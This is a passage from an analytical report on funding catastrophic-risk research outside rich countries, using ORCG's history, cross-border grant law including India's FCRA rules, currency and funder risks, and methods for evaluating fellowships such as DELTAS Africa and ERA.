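By the end of 2023, ORCG had produced four reports and four academic papers, three of them accepted by journals. One report proposed ways for Guatemala to prevent and detect new infectious diseases. ORCG had also counted three laboratories in Brazil and Argentina at the highest level of biological containment and 41 across the region at the levels just below. It found that the region had no standard rules for these laboratories. In 2024, it surveyed professionals in nine Latin American countries about biosafety, and they most wanted training and stronger regulation.

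The group's reach also grew. The newspapers *El País* and *El Tiempo* published pieces by or about it, and the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo wrote a prologue for its report on Latin America. The Global Challenges Foundation publicised the report in *Transforming risk management*, but this is weak evidence of outside interest because the report contains an interview with the foundation's director.

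Much of ORCG's AI work concerned Europe. It sent proposals to the negotiators of the EU's AI law and claims that legislators adopted several of them, which is hard to verify because so many groups lobbied on that law. In 2024 it took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and wrote a report on European supercomputers. This may have been a sensible use of its contacts in Spain, but Spain is a rich country, and a donor who gave to a "Spanish-speaking" organisation to support Latin America might have been surprised. Grant agreements should therefore name the countries as well as the language.

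By April 2025 ORCG had money for AI governance but warned that it might have to stop all its other work. In May 2026 Guillem Bas's EA Forum profile still described him as the group's AI policy lead, and the emergency appeal was still the latest of its posts listed there. ORCG may well have carried on with AI alone, but an old profile and a lack of new posts are weak evidence. Anyone thinking of funding or copying it should ask the former food and biosecurity staff what became of their projects.

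### Translating, adapting or commissioning

ORCG has translated at least one English work, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* A general argument like this is a good candidate for translation because most of it holds in any country. But the figures in this work are for the United States, and an official in Bogotá will want to know what the same reasoning implies for Colombia's budget.

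The Argentina project team took its first list of possible measures from a proposal for food security in the United States, then worked out which ones suited Argentina and who might carry them out. This saved the team from having to draw up a new list, though an adapted list may miss a measure that only makes sense locally.

New research costs the most. *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (Jorge Torres, Juan García and Guillem Bas, 2024) priced a study of Brazil's food supply at $40,000–60,000. The Argentina report may have been cheaper. In 2023 the group put its bare running costs at $12,000 a month, so two months of work cost perhaps $24,000, not counting the directors' and ALLFED's time.

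Translating a 20,000-word report would cost $2,000 at ten cents a word. Machine translation, with three days of checking by a specialist at $300 a day, would cost $900. (These rates are illustrative.) A funder could translate twenty or more reports for the price of one new study. This would be a poor use of money if the reports were about American agencies, so before choosing, a funder could ask someone in the country where a report would be used to mark every paragraph that would have to change. If most paragraphs would have to change, the funder should commission new work.

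### Spanish for officials, English for the field

The language of a document should depend on who will read it. ORCG writes long reports mainly to teach its own team the basics of a new subject. It then condenses them into recommendations for officials and turns the technical parts into papers for academics. It publishes the papers to add to knowledge, interest researchers in the region and look more credible to governments.

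| Reader | What to write | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | A short brief, with a workshop to discuss it | The one their ministry works in |
| Researchers in the region | A journal article | Spanish, with a full English abstract |
| Modellers elsewhere | A technical paper with the data | English |
| Foreign donors | A few pages on results | Usually English |

Serving all four takes a lot of time, and a group of six people shouldn't try it for every project. ORCG published its Latin America report in both Spanish and English, and presented the Argentina report in Spanish on a Friday and in English the following Monday. Repeating a talk takes a few hours, but rewriting a paper for an English-language journal can take weeks, even with a chatbot's help.

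Research on nuclear winter that appears only in Spanish gets less criticism from specialists, because few of them read Spanish. Machine translation makes this easier to fix. A reviewer in Cambridge can read a rough English version of a Spanish draft and ask about anything that looks wrong. A bilingual colleague can then check whether the problem is in the research or the translation.

Small errors in an English version can make work harder for researchers to find. The abbreviation for an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario is ASRS in English and ERALS in Spanish, but the English entries for both the report and the paper in IICA's catalogue use ERALS. Someone who searched the catalogue for "ASRS" might not find either.

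### Training before or during the work

The new team's training consisted of talks by Spanish-speaking experts, a reading group, a machine-learning course and an online course taught by Sandra Malagón of Carreras con Impacto, a Spanish-language organisation that helps people find careers in this kind of work. According to the review, the staff made satisfactory progress, but there was too much training in April and the machine-learning course should have been shorter.

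That seems right for this team. A food engineer writing about nuclear winter doesn't need to know how to train a neural network, but someone who has to advise a ministry on AI rules in June needs to know roughly how these systems work. They will probably learn it faster with a draft to finish. A couple of weeks on the basics, followed by an hour or two a week on whatever the current project needs, would be a reasonable start.

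Learning on the job is safe only if somebody catches the mistakes. ORCG responded by bringing in more expert reviewers and writing shorter reports that they could check properly. Funders should budget for reviewers from the start. Two specialists at $1,000 each would have added less than a tenth to the $24,000.

Small groups could also share an introductory course instead of each designing their own. Carreras con Impacto, or a similar organisation, could teach it to new staff from several countries and to students who might apply for future jobs. To check that the course works, the funder could ask participants to find the errors in a policy brief before and after taking it.

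### Portuguese and French

ORCG's plan for Brazil is the nearest thing to a Portuguese-language test. ORCG counts Brazil among its 20 countries because the country is important and close in language, culture, history and geography. In April 2025 ORCG saw a chance to get extreme food catastrophes into Brazil's national risk plan and was seeking $50,000–85,000 to write a technical report and policy briefs and to campaign for the change. It is unclear whether that work went ahead.

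Spanish speakers can read a good deal of Portuguese, but a brief for a Brazilian civil servant should be in Portuguese. ORCG can reuse its Spanish-language work in many countries, an advantage it would lose in Portuguese because Brazil is the only Portuguese-speaking country in Latin America. Brazil does, however, have more than 200 million people and large universities. Hiring Brazilians and giving them ORCG's Argentine model to work from would probably make more sense than sending Colombians to Brasília.

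French-speaking West Africa is less like ORCG's region. Officials and academics there mostly write in French, but many of them grew up speaking Wolof, Bambara or another language. Switching from English to French would help them, but they would still be working in a second language. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have also downgraded French from an official language to a working language since 2023, so a foreign funder that insists on French may annoy the officials it wants to reach.

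The food question would also change, because Senegal imports much of its rice. Its government would need to know how long stocks would last and what people could eat after that, while Argentina's would need to know how much food it could spare. The team could still use the same method of building a model, interviewing the responsible agencies and writing a short brief. It would need French to work with the ministry in Dakar, and Wolof to talk to many of the farmers and market traders who know how families get through a bad year.

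## Getting money across borders and keeping it coming

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the group that became ORCG, was looking for $733,000 and a fiscal sponsor for 2023. It needed a sponsor as well as money because a donor who agrees to fund a small team in several countries may have no legal way to send the money. Fees and exchange rates then reduce what arrives, and the team has to find its next grant within a year or so.

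### Four routes for a foreign grant

Paying a researcher directly suits a stipend or a trip, since no institution takes a share, but the researcher has to sort out the tax and can't easily employ anyone else. A university can employ people and usually has a finance office that can account for a grant, but it charges overhead and may take months to sign an agreement. A local charity, such as a registered think tank, is often quicker, though a foreign funder will know less about it and have more to check.

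The fourth route is a fiscal sponsor, which accepts the grant and is responsible for how the team spends it. The project can be legally part of the sponsor, which then employs the staff and owns the equipment, or it can be a separate body that receives grants from the sponsor. The difference matters most when the project leaves the sponsor, because a team inside the sponsor can take its laptops, name and unspent money only if the contract allows it. Local law still applies when the sponsor is foreign, so a Kenyan who works in Nairobi for an American sponsor still owes Kenyan tax.

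For a $5,000 project, paying the individual is usually best. A new team that plans to last could work through a sponsor for a year or two while it registers its own charity.

### What American law asks of a foundation

A US private foundation is a charity usually funded by one family or company. When it gives to a foreign organisation that the IRS, the US tax authority, has not recognised as a public charity, it normally has to follow one of two procedures.

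Under *expenditure responsibility*, the foundation keeps track of the money until the grantee has spent it:

1. Before paying, it looks into the grantee's managers and record.
2. The grantee signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated purpose, keep records, return anything it misuses and stay out of elections and lobbying.
3. The grantee usually keeps the money in a separate fund, and reports on it at least once a year.
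4. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS. If money goes astray, it has to try to recover it and hold back further payments.

The ban on lobbying usually allows advising a ministry on its disaster plan, but not campaigning to get a particular bill through parliament.

In an *equivalency determination*, a lawyer or other qualified tax adviser assesses the organisation instead of the grant, to decide whether it is the equivalent of an American public charity. The adviser reads its founding documents, checks who would get its assets if it closed and, for many organisations, examines five years of income for signs of broad public support. If it is equivalent, the foundation can treat it much like an American charity, though the adviser has to update the finding every year or two.

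The support test can be hard to pass for a catastrophic-risk group with one large donor. Universities generally don't have to pass it because they qualify as educational institutions. Expenditure responsibility makes more sense for a single grant to a new group, while equivalency is worth the legal fee if several grants will follow. A state university may need neither, since American law treats foreign governments and their agencies much like public charities.

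The IRS must approve a foundation's selection procedure before the foundation can pay individuals for study or travel. A foundation that skips a required step can owe a tax of 20% of the grant. Public charities, which include most fiscal sponsors, have more freedom but must still control how people abroad use the money. A donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, can't pay individuals.

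### India's controls on the recipient

A grant that satisfies the IRS can still be illegal in the recipient's country. India is an important case because so many people there already work on AI safety. Its Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, or FCRA, covers individuals as well as organisations, so a payment made directly to a researcher may still fall under it.

*Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (Sriram, 2026) describes India's current system for regulating foreign funding. An organisation needs either a certificate, which lasts five years, or prior permission, which covers a stated donor, purpose, amount and period. Rules that the government issued in June 2026 also require it to choose its purposes from a list of 105, name the states where it will work, and get approval to change either. For example, a group with permission to train teachers in Kerala would need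 approval before accepting a grant to study outbreaks in Bihar.

In India, organisations with foreign trustees or directors are ordinarily ineligible for foreign funding, unless the foreigners are of Indian origin. Funders who like to take a board seat should therefore not ask for one there.

The rule most likely to disrupt a partnership is India's ban, in force since 29 September 2020, on transferring a foreign contribution to any other person, according to LawX's *Section 7 of The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010*. The ban applies even if the other organisation is registered, as Conventus Law (2020) explains. An Indian university therefore can't act as lead and pay four partners, as the lead organisation does in an IDRC consortium. The funder has to make five grants, and each partner has to be entitled to receive one. The ban also rules out an Indian fiscal sponsor that makes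 grants to separate projects. A sponsor that employs the team and runs the project itself may be possible, but only an Indian lawyer can say whether a given contract would comply.

Other rules affect the timing and the budget:

- The money must first arrive in an account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi, according to Outlook Business' *Is India Tightening The Rules Around Foreign Capital?*
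- No more than 20% may go on administration. The Tribune's *Centre tightens FCRA rules, NGOs must specify purpose of funding* (2026) gives the penalty as 100,000 rupees or 5% of the excess, whichever is higher.
- Under prior permission, a grantee must show that it has used 75% of earlier money before it gets the next instalment. Financial Express' *FCRA 2.0* adds that this takes an accountant's certificate and a check on the ground.
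- If money comes through a donor-advised fund or another intermediary, the grantee must report the original donor's name, address and email.

If each instalment is meant to last a year, a grantee that has spent 75% of it after nine months has three months' money left while officials check the accounts. If the officials take four months, the money runs out a month before they finish, and somebody goes unpaid.

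An organisation must also have used at least a million rupees (roughly $11,000) of foreign money over the previous two financial years to keep its certificate. A small research group that needs only $4,000 a year from abroad would not meet this requirement.

Under a bill now before parliament, if an organisation's certificate lapsed, a government authority would take over anything it had bought wholly or partly with foreign money, according to Sriram's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026). A laboratory could lose its computers this way even after years of running on Indian donations. Assets bought under prior permission would not be at risk from a lapse, which is a reason to use that route for expensive equipment. Both houses have sent the bill to a joint committee, The Pioneer reported in August (*Rajya Sabha sends FCRA bill to joint parliamentary panel*, 2026).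 The committee may report in the winter session, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

The government says it wants foreign money to be transparent and traceable. Amnesty International's *India* condemns the June rules as sweeping new powers to police organisations. Sriram objects more narrowly that some of the rules may go further than the Act allows, which could give the courts a reason to strike them down. By mid-2026 India had 14,449 active certificates and 22,498 cancelled ones. Many of the cancelled certificates may have belonged to dormant groups, but a funder should still plan for losing a grantee halfway through a grant. The New Indian Express' *New FCRA Rules and the debate over foreign funding* counts ten changes to the rules since 2011.

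A public university may be the easiest recipient. Business Standard's *Institutions created through Act of Parliament exempted from* describes an older dispute in which the home ministry cancelled the licences of several hundred organisations, including Delhi University and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. An education ministry official replied that institutions created by an Act of Parliament didn't need a licence, because the government already audited them. Since the two ministries disagreed, a funder should get written confirmation of the university's exemption.

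### What is left of $100,000

Suppose an American donor sends $100,000 through a fiscal sponsor to a university in Nairobi. The sponsor takes 8%, the rate in the Cape Town fellowship's budget. The university adds 15% to the direct costs of the research. The 15% rate and the exchange rates in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 |
| After the sponsor's fee of $8,000 | $92,000 |
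| After university overhead of $12,000 | $80,000 |
| Exchanged at 130 shillings to the dollar | 10.40 million shillings |
| If the dollar buys 10% fewer shillings | 9.36 million shillings |
| If the dollar buys 10% more | 11.44 million shillings |

The 15% overhead is calculated on the $80,000 that reaches the research. Some universities calculate it on the full $92,000 instead, which would leave $78,200. Without the sponsor, about $87,000 would have reached the research, so a donor who can pay the university directly should do so. But if the alternative is no grant at all, the sponsor's 8% fee is a fair price.

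If the Kenyan shilling rises by about a tenth against the dollar, a one-year project funded in dollars but budgeted in shillings loses about five weeks of work. Larger moves are common. In early 2024 the shilling went from about 160 to the dollar to about 130 within three months, cutting the local value of any dollar grant by almost a fifth. The naira lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar between mid-2023 and early 2024, so a Nigerian team that had converted its whole grant to naira on arrival could no longer have afforded much that is priced in dollars.

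The best protection against exchange-rate losses is to keep money in the currency the team will spend it in. The team will pay salaries and rent in shillings, but mostly needs dollars for computing and flights. Not every university can hold a dollar account, so the funder or sponsor may have to keep the dollar part and pay those bills itself. The grant agreement should also specify who covers a loss. A 10% reserve would cover a modest fall in the exchange rate, and the team could spend it in the final months if it hadn't been needed.

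### Delays, tax and computing

An international transfer often passes through a bank in a third country, which may take a fee and ask what the money is for. A misspelt name can delay the transfer for weeks. A payment reference such as "bioweapons study" might do the same, because compliance officers would want to look into it. Funders can send a small test payment first, then pay the first two months' salary before the post begins, since a fellow with no savings can't wait six weeks for a delayed transfer.

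Tax on a stipend depends on the country and on how the contract describes the payment. Some countries exempt scholarships but tax pay for work. At an illustrative tax rate of 25%, a researcher who receives $24,000 a year keeps $18,000, and the funder would have to pay $32,000 to leave her with $24,000. Funders should state in the call for applications whether the figure is before or after tax. They should also consult a local accountant before the first payment, since an hour of advice costs far less than a dispute.

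Unlike salaries, computing costs about the same everywhere, so it is expensive relative to pay in poorer countries. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, running eight specialised chips for 200 hours costs $4,000, which is two months' pay for a researcher earning $2,000 a month. Paying the bill can also be hard. For a time in the early 2020s, several Nigerian banks let customers spend only $20 a month abroad on naira cards. A funder can avoid most of these payment problems by opening the cloud account itself and giving the researcher access, with a spending limit so that a forgotten job doesn't use up the budget.

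### How ORCG kept going

The amounts Riesgos Catastróficos Globales requested fell quickly during its first year with a full team. Each monthly figure is the amount requested divided by the number of months it was meant to cover.

| When it asked | Amount | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2023 | $733,000 | A year | $61,000 |
| Spring 2023 | $186,000 | Six months | $31,000 |
| Spring 2023, minimal spending | $12,000 | One month | $12,000 |
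| Mid-2023 | $87,000 | October 2023 to March 2024 | $14,500 |

Two months after Riesgos Catastróficos Globales's new team started work, gifts from individuals had extended its funding by two months, to July. Its larger funding applications then failed. In a mid-2023 appeal, it warned that it would have to pause its work at the end of September, just after Argentina had invited it to contribute to the national risk plan. An official who had spent months getting to know the team could have had nobody to contact there in October.

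The group survived and received larger grants for AI work. Open Philanthropy recommended $110,000 for AI policy research and diplomacy in the European Union and Latin America and, according to its grant notice, $212,510 over two years for a website on AI risk scenarios. The second grant comes to almost $9,000 a month, three-quarters of what the whole organisation had needed each month to keep running in 2023. By the end of 2024, ORCG had funding for AI through 2025 but not for its other subjects.

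Research on those subjects was not especially expensive. Jorge Torres and colleagues priced six projects for 2025, from a study of how Mexican hospitals handled Covid-19 ($25,000–40,000) to a handbook for governments on emerging risks ($100,000–150,000). The total was $280,000–435,000. In its later emergency appeal, ORCG asked for at least $55,000 within a month, partly to find out whether any funder wanted this work.

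Donors may have had reasons for not giving the group more money. A reviewer on Manifund liked the senior staff and found the projects reasonable, with a believable path to policy change. But the reviewer asked how much the projects would reduce catastrophic risk if they went about as well as possible, and doubted that they tackled the main bottlenecks in AI and biology. The reviewer thought training junior staff looked more promising, and wondered whether the group could help build a Spanish-speaking movement.

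The doubt is reasonable for AI, because the companies that matter most are in other countries. It is weaker for food, because hardly anyone else was advising South American governments on how to feed people through a nuclear winter, and even a mediocre plan might save a great many lives if a nuclear war happened. But the war may never happen, and a government may ignore the plan if it does, so sensible funders could disagree about the same proposal.

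### When the funder itself runs out

ORCG's troubles came from donors who declined to give. Grantees can also lose money that a funder has already promised.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed roughly $160 million that year, much of it to work on catastrophic risks. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees who had already been paid faced claims from FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that was also the legal home of several other projects, agreed to return about $27 million. A fiscal sponsor's debts can therefore affect projects that never dealt with the bankrupt donor. It is unclear how many of the lost grants were for people in poorer countries. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales was seeking money at a bad time in 2023, though its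 appeals that year don't mention FTX.

Public money has proved no safer. Britain cut its aid target from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income in 2021. This left UK Research and Innovation, which funds much of the country's science, about £120 million short of what it had promised to aid-funded projects, and many partnerships with universities in Africa and Asia had to shrink or stop. In February 2025 the government announced another cut, to 0.3% by 2027. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a three-year project that runs into 2028, depends partly on the same aid budget.

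The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced on 1 May 2025 that it would stop issuing grants in which an American university passes part of the money to a foreign partner, saying it needed to track the money better. It later set up a system that gives the foreign partner a linked award of its own. HIV and tuberculosis trials in countries such as South Africa had long relied on NIH money, and the gap between the halt and the new system was hard on them because their patients still needed medicine.

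None of these cuts were related to the quality of the research. The NIH policy in the donor country and the Indian ban on transfers in the recipient country both stop a lead institution from passing money to its partners. Giving each partner a separate grant takes more work but protects the partners from a rule that applies only to the lead. A team also needs a second funder and some savings in case a donor goes bankrupt or aid is cut. Three months of minimal spending would have cost Riesgos Catastróficos Globales $36,000 in 2023.

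### Short grants or core funding

A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, such as the hospital study, while core funding goes to the organisation to use as it chooses. Project grants are usually criticised for leaving the weeks between them unfunded, when the director writes applications and the best researcher looks for another job. ORCG made at least five public appeals between late 2022 and April 2025. If each took the director two weeks, which is a guess, the director spent at least ten weeks on them instead of research, not counting private applications.

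Short grants also make it hard for a group to make commitments to a government. A ministry spending two years rewriting its plan has little use for a partner who can commit to only part of that time. When donors fund only the projects they like, a group tends to drift towards their favourite subject, as ORCG did towards AI.

But core funding requires a funder to place a lot of trust in the grantee. A donor with the Manifund reviewer's doubts would have been unwise to commit three years of funding to a team with no record, and could reasonably have paid for one report to judge the team's work. Long grants can also keep a weak group running while a better one nearby gets nothing. Core funding is also harder to give in India because of the limit on administrative spending and the requirement to state a purpose.

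A funder can start with a project grant of six to nine months and, if the work is good, follow it with two years of core funding. For a team the size of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales in 2023, two years on a minimum budget would have cost $288,000, well under half of what the organization had first wanted for one year. That budget would have been tight, with no money for outside reviewers, so $350,000 would be more sensible.

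The funder should decide about renewal six months before the grant ends and, if it decides not to renew, pay for a further three months. That would give staff time to publish what they have and hand their ministry contacts to somebody else.

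## Judging whether research ties last

A funder that has to decide on renewal six months before a grant ends will rely mostly on the grantee's own report. These reports tend to list workshop attendance, papers, jobs and new courses together as achievements. But a programme can fill its workshops and publish papers without creating anything that continues after the grant ends, so the funder should judge each kind of result separately.

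### Activity, output, careers and institutions

DELTAS Africa, which Wellcome and the FCDO fund, trains health researchers through consortia of African universities and institutes. Its first phase began in 2015, cost about $100 million and supported 11 consortia. UKCDR, which coordinates British research funders, published a case study of the programme called *A major health research capacity strengthening programme to support Africa-led development*. Its long list of "Impacts" includes 15,233 participants in short courses, 2,011 fellows, 92 publications in 2020 and 88 new or refurbished facilities. The courses are activities and the publications are outputs, while the facilities may strengthen institutions if somebody maintains them. The figures don't show how many fellows were still doing research a few years later.

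Even the number of fellows is uncertain. The Science for Africa Foundation's *DELTAS Africa* says the first phase trained more than 1,500 people, from undergraduates to senior researchers. STINT (2026), a Swedish foundation for academic cooperation, describes both phases and gives a total of just over 1,167 fellows as of 2025. Perhaps only some counts include interns. The first phase cost about $50,000 per fellow if there were 2,011, but $67,000 if there were 1,500. A grant agreement should therefore define who counts as a fellow.

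The table suggests one measure for each kind of result.

| Result | Measure | When to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Eligible applicants from the target countries, and how many people finished the programme | The week it ends | More advertising brings more applicants without improving the programme |
| Output | Share of fellows with a finished study that an outside specialist would use | A year after the programme | The mentor may have done much of the work |
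| Careers | Share of all fellows who spend at least half their working time on catastrophic-risk research, by country | After two years, then after five | Some would have entered the field anyway |
| Institutions | Posts and courses that someone other than the original funder pays for | A year after the grant ends | A course can stay in the prospectus with no students |

The careers measure has to include everyone who started, even people who dropped out or stopped answering emails. ERA's list of 27 successful alumni, for example, leaves out more than 170 others.

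This measure makes little sense for a visit, because most visitors already have a job. A funder can instead check whether the visitor and host started anything new together in the second year after the visit. A paper they planned during the visit doesn't count, since they might finish it and then stop working together.

### When to measure

Measuring too early can make a good programme look bad. CARTA, a doctoral programme for staff of African universities, was one of the 11 DELTAS consortia. According to *Gender responsive multidisciplinary doctoral training program*, it had enrolled 199 doctoral fellows by the end of 2018, and 62 (31%) had graduated. But in the first four cohorts, the only ones enrolled long enough to be expected to finish, 67% had graduated.

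The date also affected whether CARTA could see a gap in graduation rates between men and women. About a third of the men and a third of the women in those cohorts graduated on time, within 4.3 years. When the team counted late graduates too, 74% of the men had finished but only 58% of the women.

CARTA's fellows had also published 651 articles. Some of these articles had more than one fellow as an author, so adding up the articles on each fellow's CV would count them more than once. The fellows already had university jobs when they enrolled and would have published something without CARTA.

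Asking fellows about their careers first becomes useful about two years after a three-month fellowship. By then most will have had to find at least one more job or grant, though those who started a doctorate may still be students. Asking after five years is better, but a funder has to decide on the next cohort sooner than that.

### The cost of one more researcher

A hypothetical cohort of 15 fellows, at the Cape Town budget of $20,500 per person, would cost $307,500. If four fellows were still in the field two years later, the programme would have spent $76,875 for each of them. But if two of those four would have been in the field anyway, the programme would have added only two researchers, at $153,750 each.

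The cost per added researcher depends heavily on a guess about how many of the four would have been in the field without the programme. If one would have been, each added researcher cost $102,500. If three would have been, the programme added one researcher for $307,500.

A funder that wants to build up research in a region may decide not to count emigrants. It then has to leave them out of both the actual total and the estimated total without the fellowship. The table continues the example.

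| Who counts | In the field with the fellowship | Without it | Added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers anywhere | 4 | 2 | 2 | $153,750 |
| Only those in the region; one person emigrates, but would have done so anyway | 3 | 1 | 2 | $153,750 |
| Only those in the region; one of the two added researchers emigrates | 3 | 2 | 1 | $307,500 |
| Only those in the region; that researcher emigrates, and so does one who would otherwise have stayed | 2 | 2 | 0 | None added |

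In the last row, the field still gains two researchers but the region gains none, so the verdict depends on the funder's purpose.

Each researcher the fellowship adds to the field costs $153,750, which would fund the $45,000-a-year post described earlier for three years and five months. The fellowship may still be the better use of the money, since someone who joins the field at 25 could work in it for decades. But if the funder knows an excellent researcher in Accra who is about to run out of money, paying her salary is probably the safer choice.

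### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Organisers can replace the guess with a comparison. They rank the applicants, admit the best 15 and ask the next 15 for permission to contact them later. After two years, they find out what all 30 are doing. If four of the fellows and two of the other 15 are working in the field, the estimated effect is two additional researchers, as in the illustration.

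Thirty people are too few for a firm answer, though. If the fellowship had no effect and six of the 30 were always going to end up in the field, choosing the fellows at random would still put at least four of those six among them about one time in three. If five cohorts together showed the same pattern, with 20 of 75 fellows and 10 of 75 near misses in the field, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the fellows' favour only about one time in thirty. Several small programmes could reach such numbers sooner by pooling their figures.

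The comparison also tends to make the programme look more effective than it is. Near misses are usually a little weaker than the people who got in, and being rejected may itself lead some people to give up. Organisers can deal with the difference in ability by choosing ten fellows on merit and drawing the last five at random from the next ten applicants. The fair comparison is then between the five who won the draw and the five who lost it, so getting an answer takes even more cohorts.

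Some applicants who narrowly missed selection will have won a place at another fellowship, and they should stay in the comparison. A strong applicant turned down for a fellowship in Cape Town may go to one in Cambridge instead, and a funder needs to know whether the Cape Town fellowship achieves anything that the Cambridge one would not.

Following up with 15 applicants who narrowly missed selection takes perhaps an hour each, plus a small payment for answering. A programme with a thousand applicants, like the one in Cape Town, has plenty of people to ask.

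### What evaluators found in DELTAS Africa

No full independent evaluation of the first phase of DELTAS seems to be public. The most informative study is Mutua's *Using the realist evaluation approach to challenge programme assumptions*, a 2026 conference abstract. Realist evaluators try to explain why a programme works for some people in some places, rather than give one verdict on the whole. They write down how the programme is supposed to work, interview participants, and correct the theory where the participants' accounts don't fit it.

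Mutua, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*, drew up the theories to be tested. They read seven DELTAS documents and 32 papers on 26 programmes at African universities, then interviewed four people who helped design DELTAS. They also asked for the consortia's progress reports, but the programme's staff said they lacked copies of some. A small fellowship should keep its reports where more than one person can find them, since this problem arose even in a $100 million programme.

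Mutua then tested the idea that well-trained individuals will go on to change their universities. He studied two consortia and interviewed their African lead researchers, support staff, doctoral students and postdocs, among others. Where university leaders supported the work, researchers published more, raised more money and moved up in their careers. Where researchers could spend more time on research than on teaching, departments got better at supervising students and set up research hubs. But where pay was poor and nobody protected time for research, people who had learned to write good grant applications were often just frustrated. Mutua concludes that universities need at least a minimal system for supporting research before trained individuals can do much to change them.

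The study covers two of the 11 consortia and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement DELTAS caused. It is also only partly independent, because Mutua works at the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, where DELTAS funded a learning programme, according to *How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts*. This link doesn't make the findings wrong, and they are unflattering to a programme that spent so much on individual fellows.

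Comparing all 11 consortia would have been difficult because each designed its own monitoring plan and the annual reporting form changed a good deal in the first couple of years. A funder that wants to compare grantees should ask them all the same five or six questions from the start and keep the wording the same.

For the second phase, the Science for Africa Foundation's *RFP Consultancy Services for DELTAS Africa Mid-Term Review* invited bids in 2025 to assess all 14 consortia. The reviewers were to rate each consortium green if it was on course to meet its objectives by 2027, amber if it could still meet them but had to speed up, and red if it was unlikely to meet them. The foundation does not appear to have published the ratings. Such ratings are easy to read, but a consortium with modest objectives can be rated green while a more ambitious one that achieves more is rated amber.

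Deciding which programme to credit is harder still. *African-led health research and capacity building* points out that key people in new African research programmes are often former trainees of older ones. Some of the results DELTAS reported in 2020 may therefore come from scholarships in the 1990s, and some of its own results won't be visible until the 2030s.

### Longer support for universities

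Sweden has supported research at universities in poorer countries since the 1970s. Doctoral students in its bilateral research programmes typically keep their posts at home and spend part of their studies in Sweden. The Swedish aid agency, Sida, has also paid for facilities that students need when they return, such as libraries and laboratories. At the University of Rwanda, those facilities and Sida's continued involvement probably mattered as much as the scholarships.

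This arrangement addresses the problem Mutua describes, because the university improves while its staff are training. But a department can look healthy for thirty years because the donor keeps paying, so evaluators have to test for lasting capacity after the donor stops. A good evaluation would also compare departments that Sida supported with similar unsupported ones at the same university. Otherwise, evaluators may credit Sida's support for growth that happened across the whole university.

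By 2023, 97% of the doctoral students in the Royal Society and FCDO's Africa Capacity Building Initiative had graduated and were working as scientists, and more than 80% were based at African scientific institutions. These figures come from the FCDO's final review, as quoted by the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, which worked on monitoring for the scheme. The results are excellent, but people who win a doctoral place in such a scheme are likely to do well anyway. The review also counts formal agreements between universities as a success, but these are weak evidence of lasting ties because a university can sign one without spending anything.

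UKRI's *Global Challenges Research Fund Growing Research Capability Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) covers a wider range of projects. The evaluators used project leaders' annual reports, an online survey, interviews and nine case studies. They found that the fund had strengthened individuals and institutions in both Britain and poorer countries, but had done less for the wider research system, such as national funding and policy. Much of the evidence came from people who had received the money. Since British institutions also gained, a funder that cares only about capacity in Malawi should ask for the Malawian results separately.

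### How far this applies to catastrophic-risk research

Mutua's finding about research time probably applies even more strongly to catastrophic-risk research. A malaria researcher returning to Kampala from a fellowship will usually have colleagues who study malaria, but a lecturer back from CSER probably won't have any who work on catastrophic risks. That makes teaching relief for returning visitors even more useful.

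The career figures are a poor guide for this field. More than 80% of the British scheme's graduates could work at African scientific institutions because those institutions have jobs for chemists and biologists. Hardly any of the institutions have jobs in AI safety. A programme in that field could train people just as well, yet most of them might leave research or move abroad. Some may stay in Nairobi and work remotely for an organisation in London. They count as researchers in the region, but no local university gains a course or a supervisor, so an evaluator should record where the employer is as well as where the person lives.

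Laboratories matter much more for research on pathogens than for philosophy or food modelling. Results probably come slowly in every subject, since a doctorate takes years whether it is on tuberculosis or nuclear winter.

### ERA's evaluation of its 2023 fellowship

Few catastrophic-risk programmes have published as much about their own performance as ERA did after its 2023 fellowship in Cambridge. ERA had written down beforehand that its talks and workshops should help fellows with their projects, teach them about the field and introduce them to people in it. Afterwards, its staff reported what had happened with each aim. Other programmes should do the same, because organisers who choose their aims after the event will tend to choose the ones they met.

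On average, fellows rated the knowledge they had gained at 8.37 out of 10, the events at 7.7 and their gains in research skills at 7.1. ERA concluded that it had taught the fellows a lot about existential risk but had been rather unsuccessful at teaching research methods. A planned shift towards networking didn't really happen, partly because August is a bad month for organising events and partly because fellows wanted to get on with their research. Staff also said how confident they were in several of their claims about the programme's culture, and this openness, along with the admitted shortcomings, makes the favourable findings easier to believe.

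These scores are most useful for comparing parts of a programme. People tend to give high marks for everything after a pleasant summer, so 8.37 on its own means little. The gap between 8.37 and 7.1 is more informative, since politeness should raise both scores. Comments can reveal more than averages. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. The most common complaint about organisation, which any organiser can fix, was that ERA put events in a calendar without clearly announcing them.

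But the scores can't show how much anyone learned. A newcomer may overestimate her progress because she doesn't yet know what is missing. Fellows who hope for one of ERA's paid follow-on positions also have a reason to give high scores, unless the survey is anonymous. A better test is to have each fellow write a one-page research proposal at the start and another at the end, and ask two outside specialists to mark them without knowing which came first. If each specialist spends half an hour per proposal, marking for 15 fellows takes 30 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3,000, about 1% of the illustrative budget.

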